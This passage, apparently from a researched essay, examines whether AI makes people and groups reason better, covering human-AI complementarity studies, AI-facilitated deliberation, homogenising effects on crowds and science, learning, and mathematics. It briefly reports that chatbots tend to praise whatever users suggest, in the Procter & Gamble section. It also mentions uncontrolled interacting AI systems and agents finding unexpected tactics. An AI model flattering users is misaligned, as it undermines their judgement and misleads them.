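Schneider's argument could succeed completely even if no one became wiser, because being part of a global brain in this sense requires little. The person with the feed qualifies even if the feed makes them more fearful and more certain of what they already believed, which she thinks is common.

Members of a collective may also lose something when the collective gains. Schneider uses the example of cells, which give up much of their independence when they form a body that processes information more efficiently. Giving up independence could be a loss to a person, though it isn't to a cell. Still, people can benefit from systems they don't understand, as most patients benefit from medicine. Whether they would benefit from a global brain depends on its goals and who sets them.

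### Systems that nobody controls

Perhaps nobody would set them. Companies test their own AI products, but Schneider worries about how products from many competing companies might interact. She calls this the megasystem control problem. Studying each product separately would be like studying one bird to explain how a flock moves. No company or government has authority over the whole, and because one app can serve several networks, even experts may not be able to tell where a system begins and ends.

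Her evidence that such systems might develop goals of their own is weak. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage. The experiment shows that AI can find tactics its designers did not expect, but not that rival products would merge into one agent.

Systems can go wrong together without merging or sharing a goal. Suppose one bookshop's program always charges 30% more than a rival's, and the rival's program always charges 1% less than the first shop. Each rule might look sensible to the shop that uses it, but every round of adjustments raises both prices by nearly 29%, and after 20 rounds a £20 book costs more than £3,000. A person would notice this quickly, but similar loops could be much harder to see among billions of AI agents that trade, negotiate and pass on information.

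A single organisation in firm control of the network could stop such loops, but Schneider doesn't find that reassuring either. The sensors and records that would warn people of epidemics and natural disasters could also let a government watch everything they do.

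## Do people and groups that work with AI reason better in experiments?

People who work with AI usually do better than people who work without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Complementarity, where the combination outperforms both, is uncommon.

If people solved problems better with AI than without it, that would be enough to make humanity better at solving problems than it is now. Complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone, matters because without it, anyone who wants the best answer has a reason to leave one of the partners out. As AI improves, that partner will increasingly be the person.

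### Help is common, complementarity is rare

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. But the combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone.

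The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

Both patterns appear in a set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, in which the AI was 73% accurate at each task. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers.

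People didn't have to overrule the AI often to produce the hotel result. The AI was right 18 percentage points more often than they were, so keeping to their own view in a random 22% of disagreements would have lowered accuracy from the AI's 73% to 69%. The people looking at birds must have been much better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two was right about 95% of the time, and together they were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

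The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.27 lower than the better partner alone when the task was to choose between fixed options, and 0.19 higher when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be chance. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its output to a person, who then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. The averages therefore apply to AI as an adviser and are weak evidence about other ways to divide the work.

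Most of these systems were older than today's chatbots. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap in the studies. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 below whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. More capable AI has evidently not been enough by itself to make the combination better than both.

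Combinations of people and AI did better on both measures when each handled different parts of a task. In the newer experiments, gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in the older ones. Neither finding shows cause and effect, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the models it covers are probably well behind those of December 2026.

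### Getting a group to use what its members know

A group can choose badly even when its members together have all the facts, because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used one to test whether an AI could help by managing the discussion.

Researchers recruited 414 people online, put them in 138 groups of three, and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each candidate had ten ratings. Every member saw the same four, plus two that nobody else in the group could see. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups could find the best one only by sharing what they knew.

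A third of the groups had no help. Another third had an AI facilitator, built on GPT-5, that wrote to the whole group. In the remaining third, the facilitator wrote to each member privately. After each new message, the model scored how useful three kinds of intervention would be: a summary, a nudge to someone who had gone quiet, and an argument for another candidate if the group was agreeing too fast. It sent a message only if the highest score passed 70 out of 100. It had no access to the ratings or the right answer.

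All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without help (33%), and in 26 of 46 (57%) with either kind of facilitator. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private messages averaged 1.9, and their difference from groups without help could be due to chance.

Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the facilitator made unanimity much more likely. If two members had already found the right candidate, winning over the third turned a failure into a success. This could explain why private messages worked so well even though they did little to increase sharing.

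The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 6.28. An earlier experiment by other researchers found that AI facilitation increased sharing but did not reliably improve accuracy. Córdova and colleagues tested strangers who met once in a text chat, and did not compare the AI with a trained human facilitator. Many real decisions have no single right answer for a group to find.

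An AI can also supply facts that nobody in the group has. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) asked groups of four or five baseball fans to forecast 34 games. In half the trials, an AI agent followed the chat, searched the web when it detected missing information and posted what it found. Groups with the agent picked the winner 76% of the time and groups without it 60%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The agent made no reliable difference to forecasts of total runs. The experiment didn't test the agent alone, so it can't show whether the agent would have done as well without the fans.

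### Linking many small groups

Three of the baseball study's four authors work for Unanimous AI, which sells a platform called Thinkscape for "conversational swarms". Discussion works best among about four to seven people, so the platform splits a large group into small ones, each with an AI agent that passes the main points to other groups. In principle, thousands of people could deliberate together this way, so it is one of the few methods that bear directly on large-scale collective intelligence.

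The company's best-known result comes from Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, a study by company staff and a researcher at Carnegie Mellon. Groups of about 35 people answered questions from an IQ test made up of visual patterns, with four minutes for each question. They got 80.5% right, while people who took the test alone averaged 45.7% with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. The groups were therefore 1.87 standard deviations above the average person, which corresponds to an IQ of 128:

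100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 = 128

Much of that gain doesn't require conversation. When the researchers simulated votes among people who had taken the test alone, the winning answers were right 64.1% of the time. The swarms did better, but the study had no groups that talked without AI agents, so people discussing a puzzle in groups of five might do nearly as well without messages from other rooms. Earlier studies compared the platform with ordinary group chat, but they measured how much people wrote and how evenly they took part.

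The company's other results are less striking. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, groups of 25 to 30 people picked fantasy football players each week for 11 weeks and outperformed 66% of the individuals who picked by survey. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (2023), 241 people guessed the number of gumballs in a jar and came closer than the now outdated GPT-4, whose estimate was off by 42%.

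Louis Rosenberg, who leads this research, argued in a guest article for VentureBeat that such groups could keep humanity competitive with AI and would be "inherently instilled with human values". The experiments give little support to either claim. They did not compare swarms with current AI, and a test of visual patterns does not measure values. Each study also used only one kind of task, so none shows that the method raises a group's general ability, if such an ability exists.

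### Helping divided groups agree

The largest experiment on AI and group discussion measured agreement rather than accuracy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the UK. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

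Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then simulated an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members ranked these, criticised the top one in private, and received revised versions to rank again.

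In 75 groups there was also a human mediator, a participant with some training who could earn a bonus for writing a popular statement. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead, and a professional mediator might have done better than these amateurs.

Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group of five split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly what would happen if one person switched to the majority side in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't increase among 372 other people who only read and rated each other's opinions. It did seem to increase when a human mediator's statement won, so the mediation may matter more than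 whether an AI does it.

The system also gave weight to minority views. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues got similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

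Agreement is valuable when people have to act together, but it is weak evidence that they reasoned well. The system doesn't check facts, so a group could get a perfect score for agreeing on something false. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that such events normally include.

Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. A statement can win approval because it is vague enough to hide a real conflict. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reviews the critics' arguments and concludes that people must also be able to see and challenge how the system used their views. Zaghouani proposes that each statement should name the remaining disagreements, and that people should be able to dispute individual clauses and veto the result. This design still needs testing.

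### AI in place of a colleague

A company may care more about whether it needs the second person than about agreement. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) studied this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. In several one-day online workshops in 2024, 791 employees worked on real product problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Experts rated the solutions without knowing which condition each came from.

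Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. So one person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague to a person with AI barely changed the average score.

AI also filled part of the colleague's role. People working alone tended to propose ideas from their own specialism, technical or commercial, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

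A second person may still have helped produce the best ideas. About 15% of the solutions from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 8% from individuals with AI and 6% from individuals without it. But the difference between pairs with AI and individuals with AI could be due to chance.

Participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop, and those with AI were worse at choosing. According to the 2026 version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, pairs without AI picked their best idea about half of the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. One possible reason is that chatbots tend to praise whatever their users suggest. People with AI still finished with better solutions because their ideas were better to begin with.

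The experiment did not test AI by itself, and many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences, so it's unclear how much they improved on what the AI would have written alone. The pairs were mostly strangers who worked together for one day. They had little experience with AI and used a model that is now old. Procter & Gamble made gifts to the Harvard institute involved in the research and had earlier paid one of the researchers as a consultant.

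### Do people still make a strong AI more accurate?

Chess is the classic case of a person improving a machine that was already the stronger player. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, players could use computers during the game. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that these human-machine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best people and the best programs. The players said they had learned where their own judgement was better than the program's.

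*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a 2026 review of chess research, cites Kasparov's account that people could make up for weaker chess play by managing several programs well. As the programs improved, the person's role shifted from strategy to quality control, according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024).

Quality control gets harder as errors get rarer. Suppose someone checks an AI's yes-or-no answers, can tell a right answer from a wrong one 90% of the time, and reverses those that seem wrong. The final answers will be 90% accurate, however good the AI is. This checker would raise the accuracy of an AI that is right 73% of the time, but would lower a better AI's accuracy from 98% to 90%. A sensible checker would reverse fewer answers as the AI improved, and would then add very little.

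The centaurs' victories are almost two decades old, so they aren't evidence that a person would improve today's much stronger programs. To look for complementarity, Shoresh simulated a team made of a strong chess program and a network trained to imitate human moves. In principle, the team could gain a lot by choosing the right player for each move. But another network learned to make this choice better than a chess expert, so machines might take over even the job of deciding when to listen to a person.

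In a more recent forecasting study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), people estimated the chances of real events in politics and business. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), times 100. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 25.

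| Forecasters | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |

The last group did better than any of the four models alone, and almost as well as a betting market, which scored 3.5. But all 42 people with AI together had an average error of about 13.6, barely better than people without it and far worse than AI alone. Most of them would have done better by copying the AI's forecast.

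Ming found that the nine successful people were more curious, more intellectually humble and better at taking other people's perspectives. But this is a pilot study, and Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards. The nine might have done well in any style, so others might not match them by copying their method.

People seem to add more to AI estimates when they know something that isn't in the data. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews a large field experiment in retail, in which automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty. But in project planning, experts and AI together estimated task durations more accurately. A planner may know that a supplier is unreliable or that a key engineer is about to leave, which historical records wouldn't show.

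People can also be useful because they make different mistakes from one another. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), 30 people answered questions before and after a group discussion. Even those who had scored highest in their groups beforehand improved, from 80.3% to 85.3% correct. Groups of three language models improved only from 78.0% to 78.5%. The result fits the worry that many similar AIs would learn little from each other, though the human sample is small and developers could try to make AI systems more varied.

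### What people add besides accuracy

AI may eventually forecast and solve problems so well that people can't make its answers more accurate. People could still contribute in other ways, though some of these are more secure than others.

People's role in supplying local knowledge is probably the least secure. In the hiring experiment, the AI could not have chosen the candidate by itself, because the facts were on three people's private sheets. But if the members had pasted their sheets into the chat, a simple counting program would have found the answer at once. People keep this role only while they know things that AI doesn't, and more sensors and shared records would shrink it. It should last longest for things that people are unwilling to share or can't put into words.

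A better forecast doesn't settle which goals to pursue. Even if the family discussing a care home knew exactly how likely the mother was to fall, they would still have to decide how much risk her independence is worth. If people care about different things, there may be no correct answer for an AI to find.

Consent depends least on how capable AI is. The Habermas Machine already predicts how people will rank a statement before they see it. Even perfect predictions would not replace asking them, just as knowing that someone would sign a contract doesn't count as their signature. The need for consent is therefore a reason to keep people in a decision even where they make it slightly less accurate. But consent doesn't make a decision good, since the members of a group can all freely agree to something that harms people outside it.

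## What happens to shared knowledge when billions rely on a few AI systems?

AI can make each person more accurate and still make people as a whole less accurate, if it leads them all to make the same mistakes. Researchers can easily miss this in experiments on small groups. The problem matters more when over a billion people get their answers from a few companies' models.

### How better guesses can make a worse crowd

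The accuracy of a crowd is related to the accuracy of its members by a simple identity:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error is the squared distance between the crowd's average guess and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared distance between each person's guess and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between each person's guess and the crowd's average guess.

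The identity holds for any set of guesses. If x is one person's guess, c is the average guess and θ is the truth, then

(x − θ)² = (x − c)² + (c − θ)² + 2(x − c)(c − θ)

The last term averages to zero over the whole crowd, because guesses above c cancel out guesses below it. What remains is the identity.

Here is an example with three people and a true value of 100:

| | Guesses | Average individual error | Diversity | Crowd error |
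|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80, 95, 125 | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| With the same AI | 108, 110, 112 | about 103 | about 3 | 100 |

The average individual error falls by more than two-thirds, but the crowd's estimate goes from exactly right to 10 too high. The AI pulled everyone's guess towards 110, so the errors no longer cancel. The three people might not notice. If the guesses are in the same order in both rows, two of them got closer to the truth and have good reason to be pleased with the AI.

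Crowds are rarely exactly right, so suppose each person's error is the sum of a part b that everyone shares and a private part with standard deviation s. In a crowd of N people, the expected squared error is b² + s² for an individual and b² + s²/N for the crowd's average.

Suppose 100 people estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error is 400 for each person and 4 for the average of their estimates. If an AI reduces the standard deviation to 3 but gives everyone a shared error of 5, each person's expected squared error falls to 34, while that of the average rises to about 25. Adding a billion people wouldn't help, because averaging doesn't reduce a shared error.

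AI doesn't always make crowds worse, though. People share errors without it too. If a shared bias had also lowered every guess in the original crowd by 10, the crowd error would have been 104, and the same AI would have greatly reduced it. An AI with a shared error below about 2 would have beaten even the unbiased crowd. AI makes a crowd worse when the AI's shared error is larger than the error left over after people's own mistakes cancel.

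### Are people's ideas becoming more alike?

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar trade-off in fiction. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning who had used AI.

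Writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher on novelty than those working alone, and 9.0% higher on usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable the story was. Writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

But the stories by writers with access to AI were more alike. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the other stories in the same group, access to one AI idea added 0.87 points and access to five added 0.72. The scores of the stories written without AI spanned about eight points, so the increase was around a tenth of that range. The experiment covered one short story per person and a single model, so it doesn't show whether the effect would build up over years or whether readers would get bored and reward something different.

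Using several models would help less if they gave similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both began their advertisements for the same phone cases with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

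In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they can score highly even when their ideas differ. Of the pairs that expressed clearly different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original research scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, but Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare it with.

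Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time supposedly offered only two, a river and a weaver. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the answers also included 36 other comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with people's answers in 13 languages. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque. Models therefore seem to vary less than people, though the difference is smaller than the word "hivemind" suggests. People also choose among the answers and edit them, which may restore some variety.

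### More papers, fewer topics

Science depends on people trying different things. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to pick out about 311,000 papers that relied on AI, and had experts check a sample. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

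To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered a region 4.63% narrower than samples of papers that didn't. The pattern appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that followed up the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less. Hao and colleagues call these researchers "lonely crowds" because many of them work on the same popular topic without building on each other's work.

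The most likely explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it move to those areas. This makes sense for each scientist, but it leaves fewer people working on questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

These results don't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and the 4.63% is a difference between them and other papers. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to their usual work, science could even have become broader. Hao and colleagues also accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect, since scientists who use AI may differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

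Most of the AI in these papers is older than today's chatbots, which might have a different effect because they can, for example, give a chemist a quick introduction to geology. The early data on generative AI fit the older pattern but cover only a few years. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the net effect on scientific creativity an open question, because AI may make it easier to search close to existing knowledge while discouraging people from searching further away.

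### Explaining the work or doing it

People who work on a problem also learn how to work on the next one. In data from Hao and colleagues, teams that used AI averaged two junior scientists, compared with almost three in other teams. If AI takes over the tasks that beginners learn from, there may eventually be fewer experts who can tell when AI is wrong.

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published the best review of the evidence on AI and learning. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected provided strong evidence of cause and effect. AI was more likely to help students learn when they used it to understand new material than when they used it to produce work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

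Several of the experiments show how AI can hinder learning when it does the work for students. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Rismanchian and colleagues studied an online maths platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students began to spend less time on text practice problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. They then did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests.

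AI that explains has had better results. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay. Those with AI knew more than those with traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. But students who had mainly used AI to draft the essay lost their advantage when they later wrote an essay without AI. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who had it write for them may have been less interested in learning.

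AI can give students the answer and still teach them. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, 199 students got feedback from GPT-5 while practising. Those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. How students use the answer may matter more than whether they have to wait for it.

Most of this research took place at universities and measured learning over days or weeks, so it can't show whether people lose skills over years. *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a 2026 OECD report that found the gains from AI often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when students no longer have it.

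Losing skills to AI could matter even if people always have it, because they need some skill of their own to notice when it is wrong. In the experiments on bird pictures and fake hotel reviews, people improved on the AI only at the task they were already good at. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* recalls that Socrates thought writing would weaken people's memories, and notes that such fears have usually proved unfounded. Losing mental arithmetic does little harm because calculators are almost never wrong, but AI is wrong more often.

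### Mathematics in 2026

Professional mathematicians now face a problem similar to the students'. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The Hindustan Times article says the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually give.

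Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, responded with a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems but hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

A solution to a famous problem used to be a good sign that mathematicians had gained new ideas. Somebody usually had to find those ideas to solve the problem, and other mathematicians then discussed them, simplified them and eventually taught them to students. AI can produce a solution without anyone gaining the ideas. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. The medallists fear that if new results keep arriving faster, fewer people will do the slow work of explaining and connecting them.

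Rushed announcements may also make people less willing to share ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of copying their approach after word of it spread. OpenAI denies that it had access to their work. Whoever is right, researchers who fear losing credit this way have a reason to keep their work private until it is finished.

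The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to ranking understanding above problem-solving. He thinks it has been good to have both mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems and those who do the reverse.

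Another critic, M. Levent Doğan, points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. His criticism of the declaration is fair, but it makes the medallists' worry more serious. If universities keep rewarding output when AI can produce papers easily, they'll get many papers but perhaps not much understanding.

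### Does knowledge that nobody grasps count?

In the other response in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always relied on results they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He sees computer-checked AI proofs as another tool for mathematicians.

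The comparison is imperfect. Mathematicians wrote the parts of the classification, so presumably somebody understood each part, even if nobody could hold all of them in mind. If no person has worked through an AI's proof, people may not understand it even collectively.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes between grasping the reasons for a belief and getting it from a reliable source. Everyone has to rely on sources for subjects outside their own field. Hila worries that reliable AI answers will also give people less reason to understand their own field. Each expert might still hold at least as many true beliefs as before, but fewer people in the community could say why those beliefs were true.

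A theorem that nobody understands can still be useful. If a computer-checked proof guaranteed that a method for simulating air flow never gave wildly wrong results, engineers could use the method safely without reading the proof. That would let people do more, but I doubt it would make them more intelligent, even as a group, because people who merely accept an AI's answer contribute very little to the solution.

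The proof would raise human intelligence once people learned something from it that helped them with other problems. The better education experiments test for this by giving students a new task without AI. That test doesn't suit every kind of work, since astronomers are rightly judged on what they can do with telescopes, but it does distinguish an AI that teaches from one that only supplies answers. The medallists accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding, and an AI that explained its proofs well might do more for mathematics than one that produced more of them.

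### Can people keep their differences?

Using a wider range of models would preserve some variety. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. But variety makes a crowd more accurate only if the models make different mistakes, not just use different words. If the true value were 100, and half of a crowd followed a model that said 110 while the other half followed one that said 90, each person would be off by 10 but the crowd's average would be correct. If both models said 110, using the second would not reduce the crowd's error. Research on metaphors and advertisements can't show which case is more common, because those tasks have no right answer.

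People can also ask a model for more unusual answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. This makes sense, since the less common metaphors for time already appeared without being requested. Jiang and colleagues instead tried a setting meant to make the model's word choice more varied, but 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues would like developers to train models for variety as well, so that it doesn't depend on users changing settings. That seems wise, because many people will probably never ask for an unusual answer.

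Better prompts can add welcome variety to stories, but they won't correct a shared factual mistake. Suppose the three people in the first example asked their AI for more varied estimates and got 90, 110 and 130 instead of 108, 110 and 112. Diversity would rise from about 3 to 267, and average individual error would rise by the same amount, from about 103 to 367. The crowd error would still be 100, because the added variety is only noise and leaves the average estimate at 110.

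*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on how the connections within a group affect its results. On easy problems, groups do best when everyone is closely connected, because a good solution spreads quickly. On hard problems with many tempting but mediocre solutions, less connected groups do better because they keep exploring. It also helps if people copy only part of each other's solutions, or work alone at first and connect gradually.

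According to the same review, a group's consensus tends to be right only when no small group of members has too much influence. An AI that everyone consults is an extreme case of concentrated influence. But most of this research covers groups of only people or only AI systems, and Hemmatian and colleagues say researchers still have to test how far it applies to mixed groups.

A simple way to apply these findings is to have people write down their own answers before consulting the AI. The three people in the example would still have recorded 80, 95 and 125. Adding the AI's 110 as a fourth guess would move the average from 100 to 102.5, for a crowd error of about 6 instead of 100. Answering first may also make people more sceptical. In a small experiment in the Stanford review, students who had to answer first rated the AI as less credible than students who could use it freely did. But in another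 experiment, making students attempt a task first didn't improve their learning, so answering first protects independent judgement better than it protects skill.

Each of these measures puts the person who takes it at a disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to others. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. A writer who turns down a popular AI's ideas adds to the variety that readers enjoy, but may get lower ratings. A scientist who chooses a question with little data may publish fewer papers than colleagues who use AI on a fashionable one. Unless journals, universities and funders reward such choices, variety will depend on people willing to accept these disadvantages.

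## Do better-informed and more intelligent people behave better?

Knowledge and intelligence sometimes improve people's conduct, but they more reliably increase what people can do. This is the main objection to the hope that AI would do good by making humanity smarter. People still choose how to use their greater abilities. For example, a chemist who understands a poison can use it or develop an antidote.

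The objection often runs together three claims:

- Information fails to change beliefs, because people reason towards the conclusions they already want.
- Changed beliefs fail to change conduct, because people carry on doing what they now think is wrong.
- Greater ability serves bad aims as well as good ones.

These claims need separate evidence. Better information would change people's behavior little if either of the first two were true, but if the third were true, it could change their behavior a great deal, sometimes with terrible results. Philosophers dispute whether someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no motive to avoid it, but researchers can study what people do in experiments without settling that.

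### Do people accept unwelcome evidence?

In 2013, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what they meant. For some people, the study was about a cream for skin rashes. Here is a table of the same kind, with round numbers:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 100 |
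| Did not use the cream | 80 | 20 |

The cream seems to do harm, because only 67% of its users got better, compared with 80% of people who didn't use it. It looks effective if you compare only the number of people, because more of its users got better than got worse, and more people got better with it than without it. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both of these shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Across the whole experiment, 59% of people answered incorrectly.

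Other participants saw the same numbers, presented as results from a study of whether banning concealed handguns raised or lowered crime. Here, politics affected the answers. Among people who were good with numbers, those whose politics fitted the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among people who were less good with numbers, the gap was 25 points.

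Kahan and colleagues think numerate people accepted the easy answer when they liked it and did the harder calculation when they didn't. A numerate Republican was 21 percentage points more likely than a less numerate one to see that a table counted against the ban, but only 3 points more likely to see that a table supported it.

This can make sense for each individual. One person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on gun policy, but they could lose friends who disagree with it. If this explanation is right, tools that help people reason could drive political opponents further apart, since each side would get better at defending what it already believes.

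Later studies have found more support for the bias than for the idea that ability makes it worse. The original team had suggested that failed replications used samples that were too small or not typical of Americans. So Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a nationally representative sample of 2,355 people, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. Each person read a table about guns, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

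People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped about equally whether or not the answer suited their politics. For guns, the topic of the original study, the political gap was 19 points among less numerate people and only 2 points among more numerate people, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

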